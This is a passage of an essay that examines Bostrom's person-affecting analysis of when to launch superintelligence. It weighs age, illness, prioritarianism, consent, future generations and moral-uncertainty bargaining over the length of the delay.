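At a 20% risk, only people over about 74 should want an immediate launch, and fewer than one person in twenty worldwide is that old. But they would lose far more from a delay than the young would gain. If the launch is today, a 20-year-old and an 85-year-old can each expect 1,120 years of life. If it comes in 21 years, the 20-year-old can expect about 1,350 years and the 85-year-old about 100. A compromise delay of eight years would give the 20-year-old about 1,280 years and the 85-year-old about 710.

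Illness can make a young person's interests like those of someone very old. Assuming a constant hazard and a cure that arrives with the launch, a patient of any age with three years left should want an immediate launch at any risk up to 76%. A patient who is certain to die before doctors can offer the new treatments gains nothing from the launch and could lose their last months to it.

How long a person should want to wait also depends on their quality of life now. Take two people who have the average 2.5% hazard and discount the future at 3% a year. A successful launch would make life a quarter better for one, who is already comfortable, and five times better for the other, who is poor and in pain. If the risk today is 50%, the first should want to wait about nine years and the second about five.

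Bostrom also expects impatient people to prefer an earlier launch. That holds only if the launch would improve their lives enough. Otherwise, as in the discounting model, impatience is a reason to wait.

### Giving extra weight to the worse off

If we simply add up years of life, a year counts the same whoever receives it. *Prioritarianism* is the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. If a treatment could give one good year to either a healthy millionaire or a poor woman with a chronic illness, a prioritarian would give it to the woman, even if both would enjoy the year equally.

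Prioritarianism is different from the diminishing returns in Bostrom's earlier model. A poor person usually benefits more from a hundred dollars than a rich one does, which is a reason to give the money to the poor person even without prioritarianism. But Bostrom imagines a rich person who has run out of cash, needs a taxi home, and would benefit just as much. A prioritarian would still rather give the money to the poor person.

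He argues that prioritarianism favours an earlier launch because the worse off have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds, and because those who are old or sick are less able to wait for better odds.

The effect can be large. Imagine a village with nine 20-year-olds for every 85-year-old, all facing the death rates in the table and a 20% launch risk. The best date for the village depends on how much weight the old receive:

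| Weight of an 85-year-old's years compared with a 20-year-old's | Best wait for the village |
|---|---|
| Half | 18.5 years |
| Equal | 13.5 years |
| Double | 7 years |
| Triple | 4.5 years |

Bostrom gives no such figures, and real populations also include everyone in between. But the village shows that a moderate extra weight can move the date by more than most of the refinements in his models do, and that prioritarianism favours speed only if the old are worse off.

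Bostrom says his argument also applies to the poor, even though poor countries have younger populations and young people can wait longer for superintelligence. Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years higher in the richest countries than in the poorest. The gap in average remaining years among people now alive is much smaller, but the poor still have fewer years left.

His argument also requires the benefits to reach the poor. With the constant hazard and no discounting, someone with 30 years left who was certain to receive the new medicine would have a stopping risk of 24%. With a one-in-ten chance of receiving it, the stopping risk would fall only to 20%, because a tenth of 1,400 years is still 140 years. With a one-in-a-hundred chance, it would fall below 8%. A prioritarian who expected the rich to keep the treatments for themselves should therefore want a later launch than one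 who expected everyone to get them.

### Who counts as worse off

Whether an 85-year-old is worse off than a 20-year-old depends on how one counts the years of a life. Bostrom considers four ways.

If the worse off are those with the fewest years left to live, the old and the sick get extra weight, which strengthens the case for an early launch.

The second measure treats people as worse off the fewer years they have lived so far. A 20-year-old has had less life than an 85-year-old, so the young get extra weight and the best date moves later. Bostrom rejects this measure using the example of a ten-year-old and a 20-year-old who both have a genetic disease that will kill them at 30. A single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the ten-year-old has the stronger claim just for having lived fewer years. He thinks their claims are equal or that the 20-year-old's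 is stronger.

The example works because both patients will die at the same age without the medicine. Most people who want to save a child before a pensioner are thinking of a child who would die at ten and a pensioner who has already reached 80. Bostrom thinks a third measure, total lifespan, explains that intuition better. On that measure, the child is worse off because ten years is a short life.

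He argues that giving more weight to people with shorter total lifespans also favours an earlier launch, at least in rich countries. He expects people who are now around 80 to have the shortest total lives, because the very old have already outlived most people and the young will benefit from decades of medical progress. Since far more people are younger than 80 than older, the young would mostly count as better off and get less weight.

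This step is doubtful. On the mortality curve used above, without any medical progress, a 20-year-old will live to 80 on average, a 60-year-old to 85 and an 80-year-old to 92, because the older two have already survived years in which others died. Progress would have to add about 12 years to the 20-year-old's life before the 80-year-old counted as worse off, and Bostrom gives no figures to show that it will. He is also less sure about poor countries, where high infant mortality lowers life expectancy at birth.

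If everyone expected a cure for ageing in 30 years even without superintelligence, people who would die before then would have far shorter lives than people who would survive to receive it. Bostrom notes that a prioritarian would then give much more weight to those who would die before the cure, and that they would want superintelligence launched soon.

Bostrom calls the fourth measure the *full cup*. On this view, it is bad to die before about 70, but living much longer adds little, just as a full cup has no room for more water. It resembles the "fair innings" argument in medical ethics that people who haven't yet had a normal lifespan should come first when care is scarce. But if people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably be 500 years, while the cup would still be full at about 70.

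The full cup is a strong reason to wait. A 20-year-old facing the rising death rate can already expect to live more than 46 of the 50 years before 70, and a perfectly safe launch would raise that to only 49. If only those 50 years counted and life got no better, the 20-year-old's break-even risk would be about 5%, instead of 96% when every year counts. It would rise to 53% if life after the launch were twice as good. People over 70 would have little to gain or lose from the launch, so a prioritarian would attend mainly to the young.

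Bostrom replies that the view confuses age with the problems that now come with it, such as pain, loneliness, failing abilities and feeling like a burden. More years with those problems may be worth little, but superintelligence is supposed to restore people's health and keep their friends alive. A 75-year-old woman with the body of a 25-year-old and a new career would have no obvious reason to think her life is complete.

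He also cites a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues, who asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a year of life they would give up to spend the rest of it in excellent health. More than two thirds would give up a month at most. People who made decisions on the patients' behalf underestimated how much the patients wanted to live. A year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up even less time.

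The study is good evidence against the strict version of the full-cup view, because these patients were well past 70 and ill, yet still valued their time highly. It is much weaker evidence that anyone would value a ninth century of life, because the patients were choosing between extra weeks of life and better health, and someone can badly want another year without caring whether they live to 900. A milder version of the view, in which later centuries still count but for less, is close to the diminishing returns in Bostrom's model.

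### What people want besides more years

People who want a long life usually want other things too, and some of those wishes affect when they would like superintelligence to be launched. An old woman who loves her grandchildren may want a later launch than she would if she considered only her own health. Bostrom answers that young people also love their parents and grandparents and may want an earlier launch for their sake, so the two effects may roughly cancel out.

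Concern for relatives cancels out in the total but can greatly change what each person wants. If an 85-year-old had three 20-year-old grandchildren and cared about each of their lives as much as her own, her choice would change from an immediate launch to a wait of four and a half years. If a 20-year-old cared that much about one 85-year-old grandparent, the 20-year-old's choice would change from a 21-year wait to an immediate launch. Families may therefore disagree less than the table of ages suggests.

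Concern for humanity's survival always favours safety, so it doesn't cancel out in this way. One LessWrong reader reran Bostrom's basic model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% risk and 10% safety progress, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months and could still expect about 1,000 years of life. People willing to give up half their life expectancy would wait at least 28 years in every case the reader tried.

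With the more realistic death rate for the whole population, which starts at 0.76% a year, giving up 10% would allow a wait of about 22 years instead of eight. Living people lose little by waiting for the final safety improvements compared with what they stand to gain, so even a modest wish for humanity to continue has a large effect on the date. However, the 10% is an assumption, and the result depends on whether people would make that sacrifice.

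In the LessWrong discussion, one critic pointed out that governments plan centuries ahead when they regulate nuclear waste, and thought almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe. Bostrom replied that governments spend much less on such concerns than on benefits for current citizens, and often leave large debts to later generations. He thought "benefit currently existing citizens" was a poor description of what governments do, but a better one than equal concern for everyone who might ever live.

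Both can be right, because people may care about humanity's future but care more about their own lives. Falling birth rates, which another reader took as a sign that people care little about posterity, are weak evidence for that view. A couple may stop at one child because they are short of money or time, and still want humanity to survive.

Some people may not want to live for many centuries. One reader noted that many people, religious or not, distrust attempts to escape death, and asked whether the calculation should reflect their wishes or only those of people who welcome such technology. In the basic model, someone who wanted only about 20 extra years should wait almost 11 years at a 20% risk.

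The AI researcher Jan Kulveit also said that people may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom thought that AI could help by explaining things better and perhaps by improving people's minds. He added that most people already find the devices around them mysterious. This is a fair reply if people want to know how things work, but it is less convincing if they want to keep a familiar way of life or want humans to keep making the important decisions, since a better explanation would not give them either.

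### Who would be asked

A heart patient agrees to the operation, but nobody has asked most people whether to launch superintelligence. Kulveit objected that Bostrom's use of the surgery analogy leaves out the patient's preferences and has a utilitarian planner decide whether and when to operate.

Bostrom disagreed. He wrote that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but someone else can still work out the trade-offs to help the patient choose. Likewise, he argued, one can study how different launch dates would affect various interests without saying who should pick the date. He added that the process that settles the matter will probably not be "morally optimal or maximally legitimate", so the practical question is how people with some influence over it should use that influence.

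This is a good defence of doing the calculation. A doctor who tells a patient that an operation has a 5% death rate hasn't forced the patient to have it. But the analogy is incomplete, because the patient can refuse the operation after hearing the odds, whereas someone who objects to a launch faces the same risk as its supporters.

Olle Häggström, who demands the consent of a solid majority, criticises Bostrom more harshly. He calls leaving consent out of the paper a sign of "a shockingly elitist mindset". He also objects that Bostrom mostly considers people's well-being and not their preferences, and that the section on caring for others covers only people now alive. Häggström himself cares about future generations, so the analysis omits a preference held by at least one living person.

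Häggström imagines asking an average person what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000. He expects them to ask, in obscene terms, what he has been smoking, rather than to answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. A defender of the calculation could say that people are confused about their real interests and would accept the gamble if they thought clearly. Häggström calls this paternalism. He doesn't reject all paternalism, but he rejects a kind that offers people very long lives at a 95% risk of killing everyone.

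Bostrom's basic model favours an immediate launch at a 95% risk only if safety research achieves almost nothing, and Bostrom writes that his analysis does not support any particular policy by itself. Häggström anticipates this reply and calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown the conclusions whenever someone objects. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leave the one that includes future generations for later. The thought of policymakers reading it gives him nightmares, and he worries that the paper will encourage Dario Amodei to go faster.

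Häggström acknowledges that Bostrom stressed the well-being of future people in earlier work, including *Astronomical Waste*. That work weakens the complaint about the order of publication, although it doesn't calculate a launch date for superintelligence. The worry about misuse is more reasonable, and Bostrom partly shares it. When Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper to support speeding up AI and ignore its caveats, Bostrom called that plausible and said the same of much of his other work. He doubted he could prevent it without spoiling whatever value his writing had.

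A vote would not remove the conflict between young and old. If all the world's adults voted for the date that gave them the longest life expectancy, the result would be close to the date preferred by the median adult, who is a little over 40. At a 20% risk and the death rates in the table of ages, that is a wait of about 13 years. Maximizing the total of everyone's expected years gave a wait of about eight years. The vote produces a later date because an 85-year-old who would lose hundreds of years by waiting has the same vote as a 30-year-old who would gain a few dozen. Children have the most reason to wait but would not have a vote.

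### What surveys can show

Häggström's description of the average person is a guess, and so is Bostrom's expectation that few people would accept a coin flip between death and doubling their remaining years. The survey by Schubert and colleagues offers some evidence about what people care about. Its participants did not judge extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction.

Schubert and colleagues found that an important reason for this answer was that participants focused on the immediate deaths and suffering rather than the long-term consequences. This fits Bostrom's focus on existing people fairly well. But participants found extinction uniquely bad if it meant losing a utopian future. Bostrom's calculation assumes that a successful launch would lead to long and much better lives, so people who accept that assumption may think extinction is worse than the main result suggests,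 and may want more safety before the launch.

The survey by Schubert and colleagues is also limited because it tested a moral view common among existential risk researchers, not how much danger people would accept. None of the disasters came with a chance of a longer life. Someone can think extinction is only slightly worse than near-extinction and still refuse to risk either, or think it is uniquely bad and still accept a small risk of it to save a dying child.

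The American and Chinese answers in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* also don't show how much risk of extinction people would accept for a cure for ageing. Someone who would accept a 1% risk and someone who would accept none could both say that extinction would be bad.

Asking people whether to slow or ban superintelligence would come closer to the policy question, but the answers would be hard to use in Bostrom's formulas. One respondent might support a ban because he fears for his job, distrusts AI companies or doubts that the cures will arrive. None of those reasons shows what risk he would take if he believed in the cures. Another might oppose a ban because she thinks a catastrophe is impossible, which doesn't show that she would accept a 20% risk.

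A more useful survey would specify the risk and the benefit. It could ask people for the largest chance of immediate death they would accept in return for centuries of healthy life, first if only they would die and then if everyone would. If people accepted a 10% risk in the first case but only 1% in the second, the difference would show how much they cared about other people's lives, humanity's survival and the right of others to refuse. Their answers might still be unreliable, because people have no experience of living for centuries and may change their minds when they fall ill.

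## Future people, and combining the two views

Young and old people alive now may want different launch dates. The date also matters to people who don't exist yet, including the roughly 130 million children born in each year of a delay. The simplest person-affecting view leaves these children out. Other versions count some of them, which can change the best date.

### Whom a person-affecting view counts

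*Presentism* counts only people who are alive at the time of the decision. *Necessitarianism* counts people who will exist whatever anyone decides. *Actualism* counts everyone who will in fact exist. All three views count a 40-year-old patient. Actualism counts a girl born five years from now, presentism does not, and necessitarianism counts her only if she would exist whichever launch date the world chose.

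These views all draw on Jan Narveson's. He was neutral about creating happy people because happiness always belongs to someone, and nobody misses out if a child is never conceived.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom describes the person-affecting view as concern for people who exist now and people who will come to exist. He explains in a footnote why this includes hardly any of the people who might one day settle other stars. An action with a large effect on the future also changes which sperm fertilise which eggs, so different actions lead to different sets of people. Almost no future person would exist whichever action we took, so almost none of them can be better off under one action than under another. Bostrom makes an exception for embryos and fetuses, which already exist and may become people. There are about 100 million at any time, excluding pregnancies that will end early. Including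 them would add only about 1% to the number of people who count, so it would hardly affect the best date for superintelligence.

This is the *non-identity problem*, which Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He asked how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways. Without trains, our ancestors would have met other partners or conceived children at other times. Superintelligence would probably change daily life at least as much. If it launched in 2040, hardly anyone under 20 in 2070 would also have existed had it launched in 2050.

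Some choices seem wrong even though they are worse for nobody. Parfit imagines a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a baby now and gives it a bad start in life. If she waited, she would have a different child, with a better start. Having the baby now isn't worse for that baby, who would otherwise never have existed, yet most people think she has a reason to wait. Launching superintelligence hastily could have the same effect on a much larger scale. Suppose the launch kills nobody but damages the world so that everyone born later has a tolerable life instead of an excellent one. If their lives are still worth living, the launch is not worse for any of them, because they would not have existed without it.

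Long lifespans make this case less troubling for presentism. If a successful launch gave people alive now 1,400 more years on average, 87% of them would still be alive two centuries later and would suffer from the damage too, so presentism would give them a strong reason to avoid that damage. This reasoning doesn't apply if the launch kills everyone, because nobody alive now would survive to share the loss with the unborn.

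### What happens to the best date

With a launch risk of 20%, safety progress of 10% a year and realistic death rates, the best delay for people alive now is about eight years. By then, about a billion children will have been born. Under presentism they count only once they exist, so as they are born the best delay grows to about 11 years.

Under actualism, following a plan to launch in eight years would make a longer wait better. The extra billion children would exist and therefore count, and including their low death rates favors waiting longer. A plan to launch in 11 years avoids this problem, because another year of waiting would then harm everyone alive as much as it would benefit them.

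Under necessitarianism, the best launch date is eight years away if an immediate launch is possible. Children born later do not count, because a failed launch today would mean they never existed. If a treaty ruled out any launch for ten years, however, most children born in that time might exist whichever later date the world chose. They would then count, and the best date would move towards 11 years. This view therefore has the odd implication that a treaty can change a child's moral importance.

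| View | Children born during a delay | Best wait at a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Presentism | Count only once they exist | 8 years, later revised to 11 |
| Necessitarianism | Count only if every available choice includes them | 8 years |
| Actualism | Count if the delay happens | 11 years |
| Total view | Count, as does everyone born later | 29 years |

So these versions differ by only about three years, and all are far from the total view. The versions differ more about bad futures. Suppose a launch led to billions of people living in misery. Those people wouldn't count under presentism, because they don't exist now, or under necessitarianism, because they wouldn't exist without the launch. They would count under actualism, because they would actually exist and suffer. Many people who feel no duty to create happy lives still think it wrong to create miserable ones, and actualism fits that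 belief best.

Parfit moved further from Narveson in his 2017 paper, arguing that causing someone to exist with a good life can benefit that person, even though not existing would not have been worse for them. A person-affecting view that includes this claim can count all future people, and may then imply a wait close in length to the total view's.

### The hardest cases for counting only the living

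Suppose a launch is certain to give everyone 1,400 years of healthy life but will also make everyone infertile. In the go/no-go model, the probability of catastrophe is zero because the launch kills nobody. A presentist should therefore launch today, even though humanity would eventually die out.

A LessWrong reader raised a smaller version of this problem. In one society, ten happy people never age. In another, people grow old, have children and die, so that there are always ten happy people. Over a thousand years, each society contains 10,000 years of life. On the total view, the two are equally good, apart from the pain of bereavement. Presentism counts all 10,000 years in the ageless society but only the first ten people's lives in the other, or 400 years if each person has 40 left. On that count, the ageless society is 25 times as good over a thousand years and 25,000 times as good over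 a million. Many people would prefer a world without ageing, but few would prefer it by that much.

The sharpest critic in the thread compared the person-affecting stance to the outlook of someone who wants to live and doesn't care how many others die for it. That comparison is unfair, because presentism gives a stranger as much weight as oneself. As another reader replied, many people who devote their lives to helping others sincerely hold such views, and altruism doesn't obviously require creating new happy people while existing ones suffer.

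Bostrom replied that philosophers commonly work out what follows from a position without endorsing it, and that this position has "a distinguished pedigree". He added that his earlier papers took an impersonal perspective, which is even further from how governments decide, and asked whether the critic would condemn those too. The critic answered that they had fewer obviously absurd consequences. Bostrom's defence justifies studying the view, but it doesn't make the infertility case any easier to accept. Most living people want humanity to continue, but that doesn't help either, because presentism would then object to extinction only for as long as they went on wanting it.

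The objection that earlier generations would have gambled humanity away, as with the alchemist's potion, is stronger if every generation gets an offer. Suppose each generation has an elixir with a 0.1% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life, a 3.3% chance of killing everyone, and otherwise no effect. If people have 40 years left on average, the chance of a longer life adds about 1.36 years to their life expectancy and the risk of death subtracts 1.32, so drinking is the better choice under presentism. If every generation drank, then after 200 generations, roughly the number since the invention of writing, there would be a 97% chance that humanity had died out and only a 3% chance that someone had found a working elixir.

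No real elixir ever offered such odds, and humanity owes its survival to that rather than to good principles. A presentist can accept this as luck. It is harder to accept that the presentist verdict changes with the date. Under presentism, our lives would have counted for nothing in 3000 BC when people decided whether to drink the elixir, but they count in full now that we are alive, so we should be glad that nobody drank it.

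### The hardest cases for the total view

Adding up well-being commits the total view to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Ten billion people whose lives are each worth 100 units have a total of one trillion units. Two trillion people with lives barely worth living, at one unit each, would have twice that total, so the total view ranks the larger population as better.

It could matter for superintelligence. If one kind of launch led to 10^20 people with lives as good as ours, and another to 10^23 people with lives a hundredth as good, the second would be better on the total view, because its total wellbeing would be ten times as large. Bostrom's calculation assumes that a civilisation able to settle the stars could at least make its people's lives worth living, but lives barely worth living would meet that standard.

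Some defenders of the total view accept the repugnant conclusion and say our intuitions about such large numbers are unreliable. Others give up strict addition, and Bostrom notes that his argument for safety can still hold without it. If diversity is part of what matters, for instance, each additional billion people may add less value than the last, but safety can still come first as long as some large part of value keeps growing with the population. The 29-year wait is even less sensitive to population size, because it depends on the yearly background risk and the rate of safety progress, not on how many people would live after the launch. Someone who rejects the repugnant conclusion can still favour that wait if they value a long future far more than the next few decades.

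A more direct objection is that, at realistic death rates, about 2.7 billion of the people alive now would die during those 29 years. Waiting 29 years instead of eight would lower the launch risk from a little over 8% to just under 1%, which would protect the living as well as the unborn. But about 1.5 billion more of today's people would die before they could receive the new medicine. On the total view, they should give up that medicine largely for the sake of people who may never exist.

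One reader in the LessWrong thread called it ghastly to treat everyone alive as a rounding error. A defender of the total view can answer that it gives a living person exactly as much weight as anyone else, and that future people outnumber the living even after their lives are multiplied by the probability that they will exist. This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but it doesn't address the worry that people are not replaceable. A woman would reasonably reject the total view's implication that if she dies and a child is born who enjoys the years she would have had, nothing is lost apart from the grief of those who knew her.

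### Deciding without knowing which view is right

Each view has a consequence that most people would find hard to accept, so a reasonable person may be unsure which is right. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes a government deciding whether to tax carbon emissions. The government knows that the tax would make people poorer now and improve the lives of later generations, but it doesn't know how to weigh the two. Similarly, someone choosing a launch date could know every probability and death rate and still not know whether to wait eight years or 29.

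The simplest response is to follow the moral theory that seems most likely to be true. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, point out that the answer then depends on how one divides up the theories. Someone who gives the person-affecting view a 60% chance of being right and the total view 40% should follow the person-affecting view and launch after eight years. But if they split the 60% equally between presentism, necessitarianism and actualism, each has only 20%, and the total view becomes the most likely. They should then wait 29 years, although their moral beliefs have not changed.

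The alternative of choosing the option most likely to be right ignores how much is at stake. Newberry and Ord illustrate this with a diner called Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives a 40% chance to a theory on which only human welfare matters, which favours the pie because she would enjoy it most. The linguine has the best chance of being permissible, at 50%, since it is acceptable if clams don't matter or if the only rule is against pork. The curry has a 30% chance, because on theories that ignore the clams she should choose a dish she would enjoy more. But by ordering the curry she would lose some pleasure at most, while the other dishes risk a serious wrong, which is intuitively a reason to order it.

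MacAskill and colleagues defend a rule that takes the stakes into account. They call the strength of a theory's reasons for an option the option's *choiceworthiness*. The rule is to multiply each option's choiceworthiness on each theory by the probability that the theory is true, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. The total is the moral equivalent of expected value, and they recommend the rule as the default wherever the sums make sense.

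If we apply this rule to the launch date and use a year of life as the common unit, the total view determines the decision. Eight billion people living for 1,400 years would live about 10^13 years in total. A settled supercluster could hold 10^23 people at once, so it would contain as much life in about four thousandths of a second. Even if the total view had only a one-in-a-billion chance of being true, a single year of such a future would outweigh everything that people alive now could gain.

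The gap narrows if people alive now could share in that future. Bostrom argued in 2003 that it would be unwise to put the chance of this below about 1%, and that people might then live for billions of subjective years with greatly expanded minds. But even if eight billion people were certain to live for a billion years each, the supercluster's population would live as many years in total in about 40 minutes.

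Newberry and Ord describe two objections to the rule. One is *fanaticism*, in which a theory dominates the decision because the stakes under it are enormous, however unlikely it is to be true. The other is that there is no widely accepted way to compare choiceworthiness between theories. The calculation above assumed that a year of life matters equally on both views. But presentism gives no value to a year lived by someone not yet born, so it is unclear why its scale should match that of a theory that counts 10^23 such people.

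### Giving each view an equal say

One remedy is to score each possible wait from 0 to 1 under both views. Suppose the possible waits run from eight to 29 years. On the person-affecting view, eight years scores 1 and 29 years scores 0. On the total view, those scores are reversed. Waits in between are scored by where their value falls between the worst and the best. If the two views are equally likely to be true, a 17-year wait has the highest average score, with about 0.78 on each view.

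A score of 0.78 is high for a compromise because moving the launch a short way from either view's best date makes the outcome only slightly worse by that view's measure. Waiting 17 years instead of eight lowers the life expectancy of people alive now from 1,200 years to about 1,150, but it raises humanity's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch from about 91% to 95%, close to the maximum of about 96%.

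The length of each scale depends on which options are on the list. Never launching is terrible on both views, so adding it to the list makes it the zero on both scales. Waiting 29 years instead of eight then lowers the person-affecting score by about 21% of its scale, while waiting eight years instead of 29 lowers the total view's score by only about 6% of its scale. The best compromise falls from 17 years to 12, although neither view supports the added option. Newberry and Ord mention that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend giving each theory's scores the same *variance*, a measure of how widely they are spread. One extreme option then has less influence if there are many others, but the result still depends on the list.

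The moral parliament, in which Bostrom gave the person-affecting stance a caucus, is another way to share power. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability of being true, and the delegates negotiate and vote. Bostrom first suggested the idea in 2006 and developed it with Ord. In an informal presentation, Bostrom (2009) called it a kind of metaphor that seemed to get things "roughly right". Newberry and Ord suggest a voting rule called *proportional chances*. An option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning, so a majority can't ignore everyone else, and even a small party has something to trade.

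### A bargain over the length of the delay

Suppose the person-affecting view and the total view each have half the seats. If they can't agree, each votes for its favourite date, and the parliament in effect tosses a coin between eight years and 29. Both sides can do better by agreeing on a date in between:

| Outcome | Life expectancy of people alive now | Chance that humanity survives the wait and the launch |
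|---|---|---|
| Launch after 8 years | 1,200 years | 90.7% |
| Launch after 29 years | 959 years | 96.2% |
| Coin toss between the two | 1,079 years | 93.4% |
| Launch after 17 years | 1,146 years | 95.0% |

Going by the middle column, the person-affecting delegates prefer any wait shorter than about 22 years to the coin toss. Going by the last column, the total view's delegates prefer any wait longer than about 12.5 years. The two sides could agree on any wait between those figures, and at 17 years they gain about equally, each measured on its own scale.

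Each side judges by its own way of counting whether the deal is better than the coin toss, and neither has to accept the other's. The total view's delegates may believe that 10^23 lives are at stake, but this doesn't give them more seats. The parliament therefore avoids both fanaticism and, in this simple case, most of the difficulty of comparing theories.

If someone leans towards one view, the range of possible deals moves with the seats:

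| Chance that the total view is right | Waits that both sides prefer to drawing lots | Best wait on equal scales |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.5 to 16.5 years | 12 years |
| 50% | 12.5 to 22 years | 17 years |
| 80% | 17 to 26 years | 23 years |

These dates do not come from Bostrom or from Newberry and Ord, and they depend on the uncertain 10% rate of safety progress. But they show how much the answer depends on the method used to combine the two views. Someone who gives the total view a 20% chance should wait eight years if they follow their favourite theory, about 12 if they bargain and 29 if they add up life-years. The dates also show why a result that counts only people alive now does not settle whether to delay superintelligence. One LessWrong reader suggested that one faction of Bostrom's moral parliament had taken control, because the other delegates would surely have asked him to frame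 the paper differently.

The delegates could also trade across issues. The total view's delegates could offer more spending on ageing research in return for a later launch. If this research halved death rates from the start, people alive now could wait 17 years and still expect about 1,250 years of life, more than the 1,200 they could expect from their preferred launch date without the research. Even after a 29-year wait, they could expect about 1,165.

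Money is easier to divide between the two views than a launch date, because the world can launch superintelligence only once. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss splitting donations between causes in proportion to one's confidence in the theories that recommend them, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. They report that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. A government evenly divided between the two views could spend half of a budget on medicine for people alive now and half on preventing extinction, whatever launch date it chose.

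### What both views favour

Some measures would win votes from both sides without any bargain. The clearest example is safety research that causes no delay. If more funding raised safety progress from 10% to 15% a year, the total view's best wait would fall from 29 years to about 21, while the best wait for people alive now would stay at about eight. Launching after those eight years would carry less risk than before, and the two sides would disagree less. The exception is research that tempts a reckless government to launch when it otherwise would not have.

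Both sides also have a reason to agree on a level of risk instead of a date. The 17-year deal assumes that research will have cut the risk to 3.3% by then. If the risk fell by only 5% a year, it would still be 8.4% after 17 years, and the total view's delegates would regret the deal. If it fell by 20% a year, it would reach about 3.3% after eight years, and people would go on dying for nine more years for a much smaller gain in safety. A rule that allowed a launch once tests showed a risk below 3.3% would protect both sides from a bad forecast. It would need reliable tests, and the delegates would have to agree in advance on what to do if progress stalled first.

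Research on ageing that doesn't need superintelligence helps both sides because it makes waiting less deadly. If it halved death rates, the best wait for people alive now would rise from eight years to about 13, even if they cared nothing for future generations. Bostrom told a reader that if people could somehow become safe individually and collectively, the person-affecting perspective would favour a much slower and more cautious pace. He added that anti-ageing treatments would have to be cheap enough to reach most of the world.

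Several readers asked why Bostrom had not considered *cryonics*, the freezing of people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. If it worked, someone who died during the delay might still benefit from the launch. He agreed that progress in cryonics would justify longer waits, and thought there was a fair chance that existing technology already preserves people well enough. If half of those who died chose preservation and half of the preserved could be revived, a delay would take about a quarter fewer lives. But he considered the social obstacles formidable, and so few people have signed up in the decades cryonics has been available that it currently makes no difference to the best launch date.
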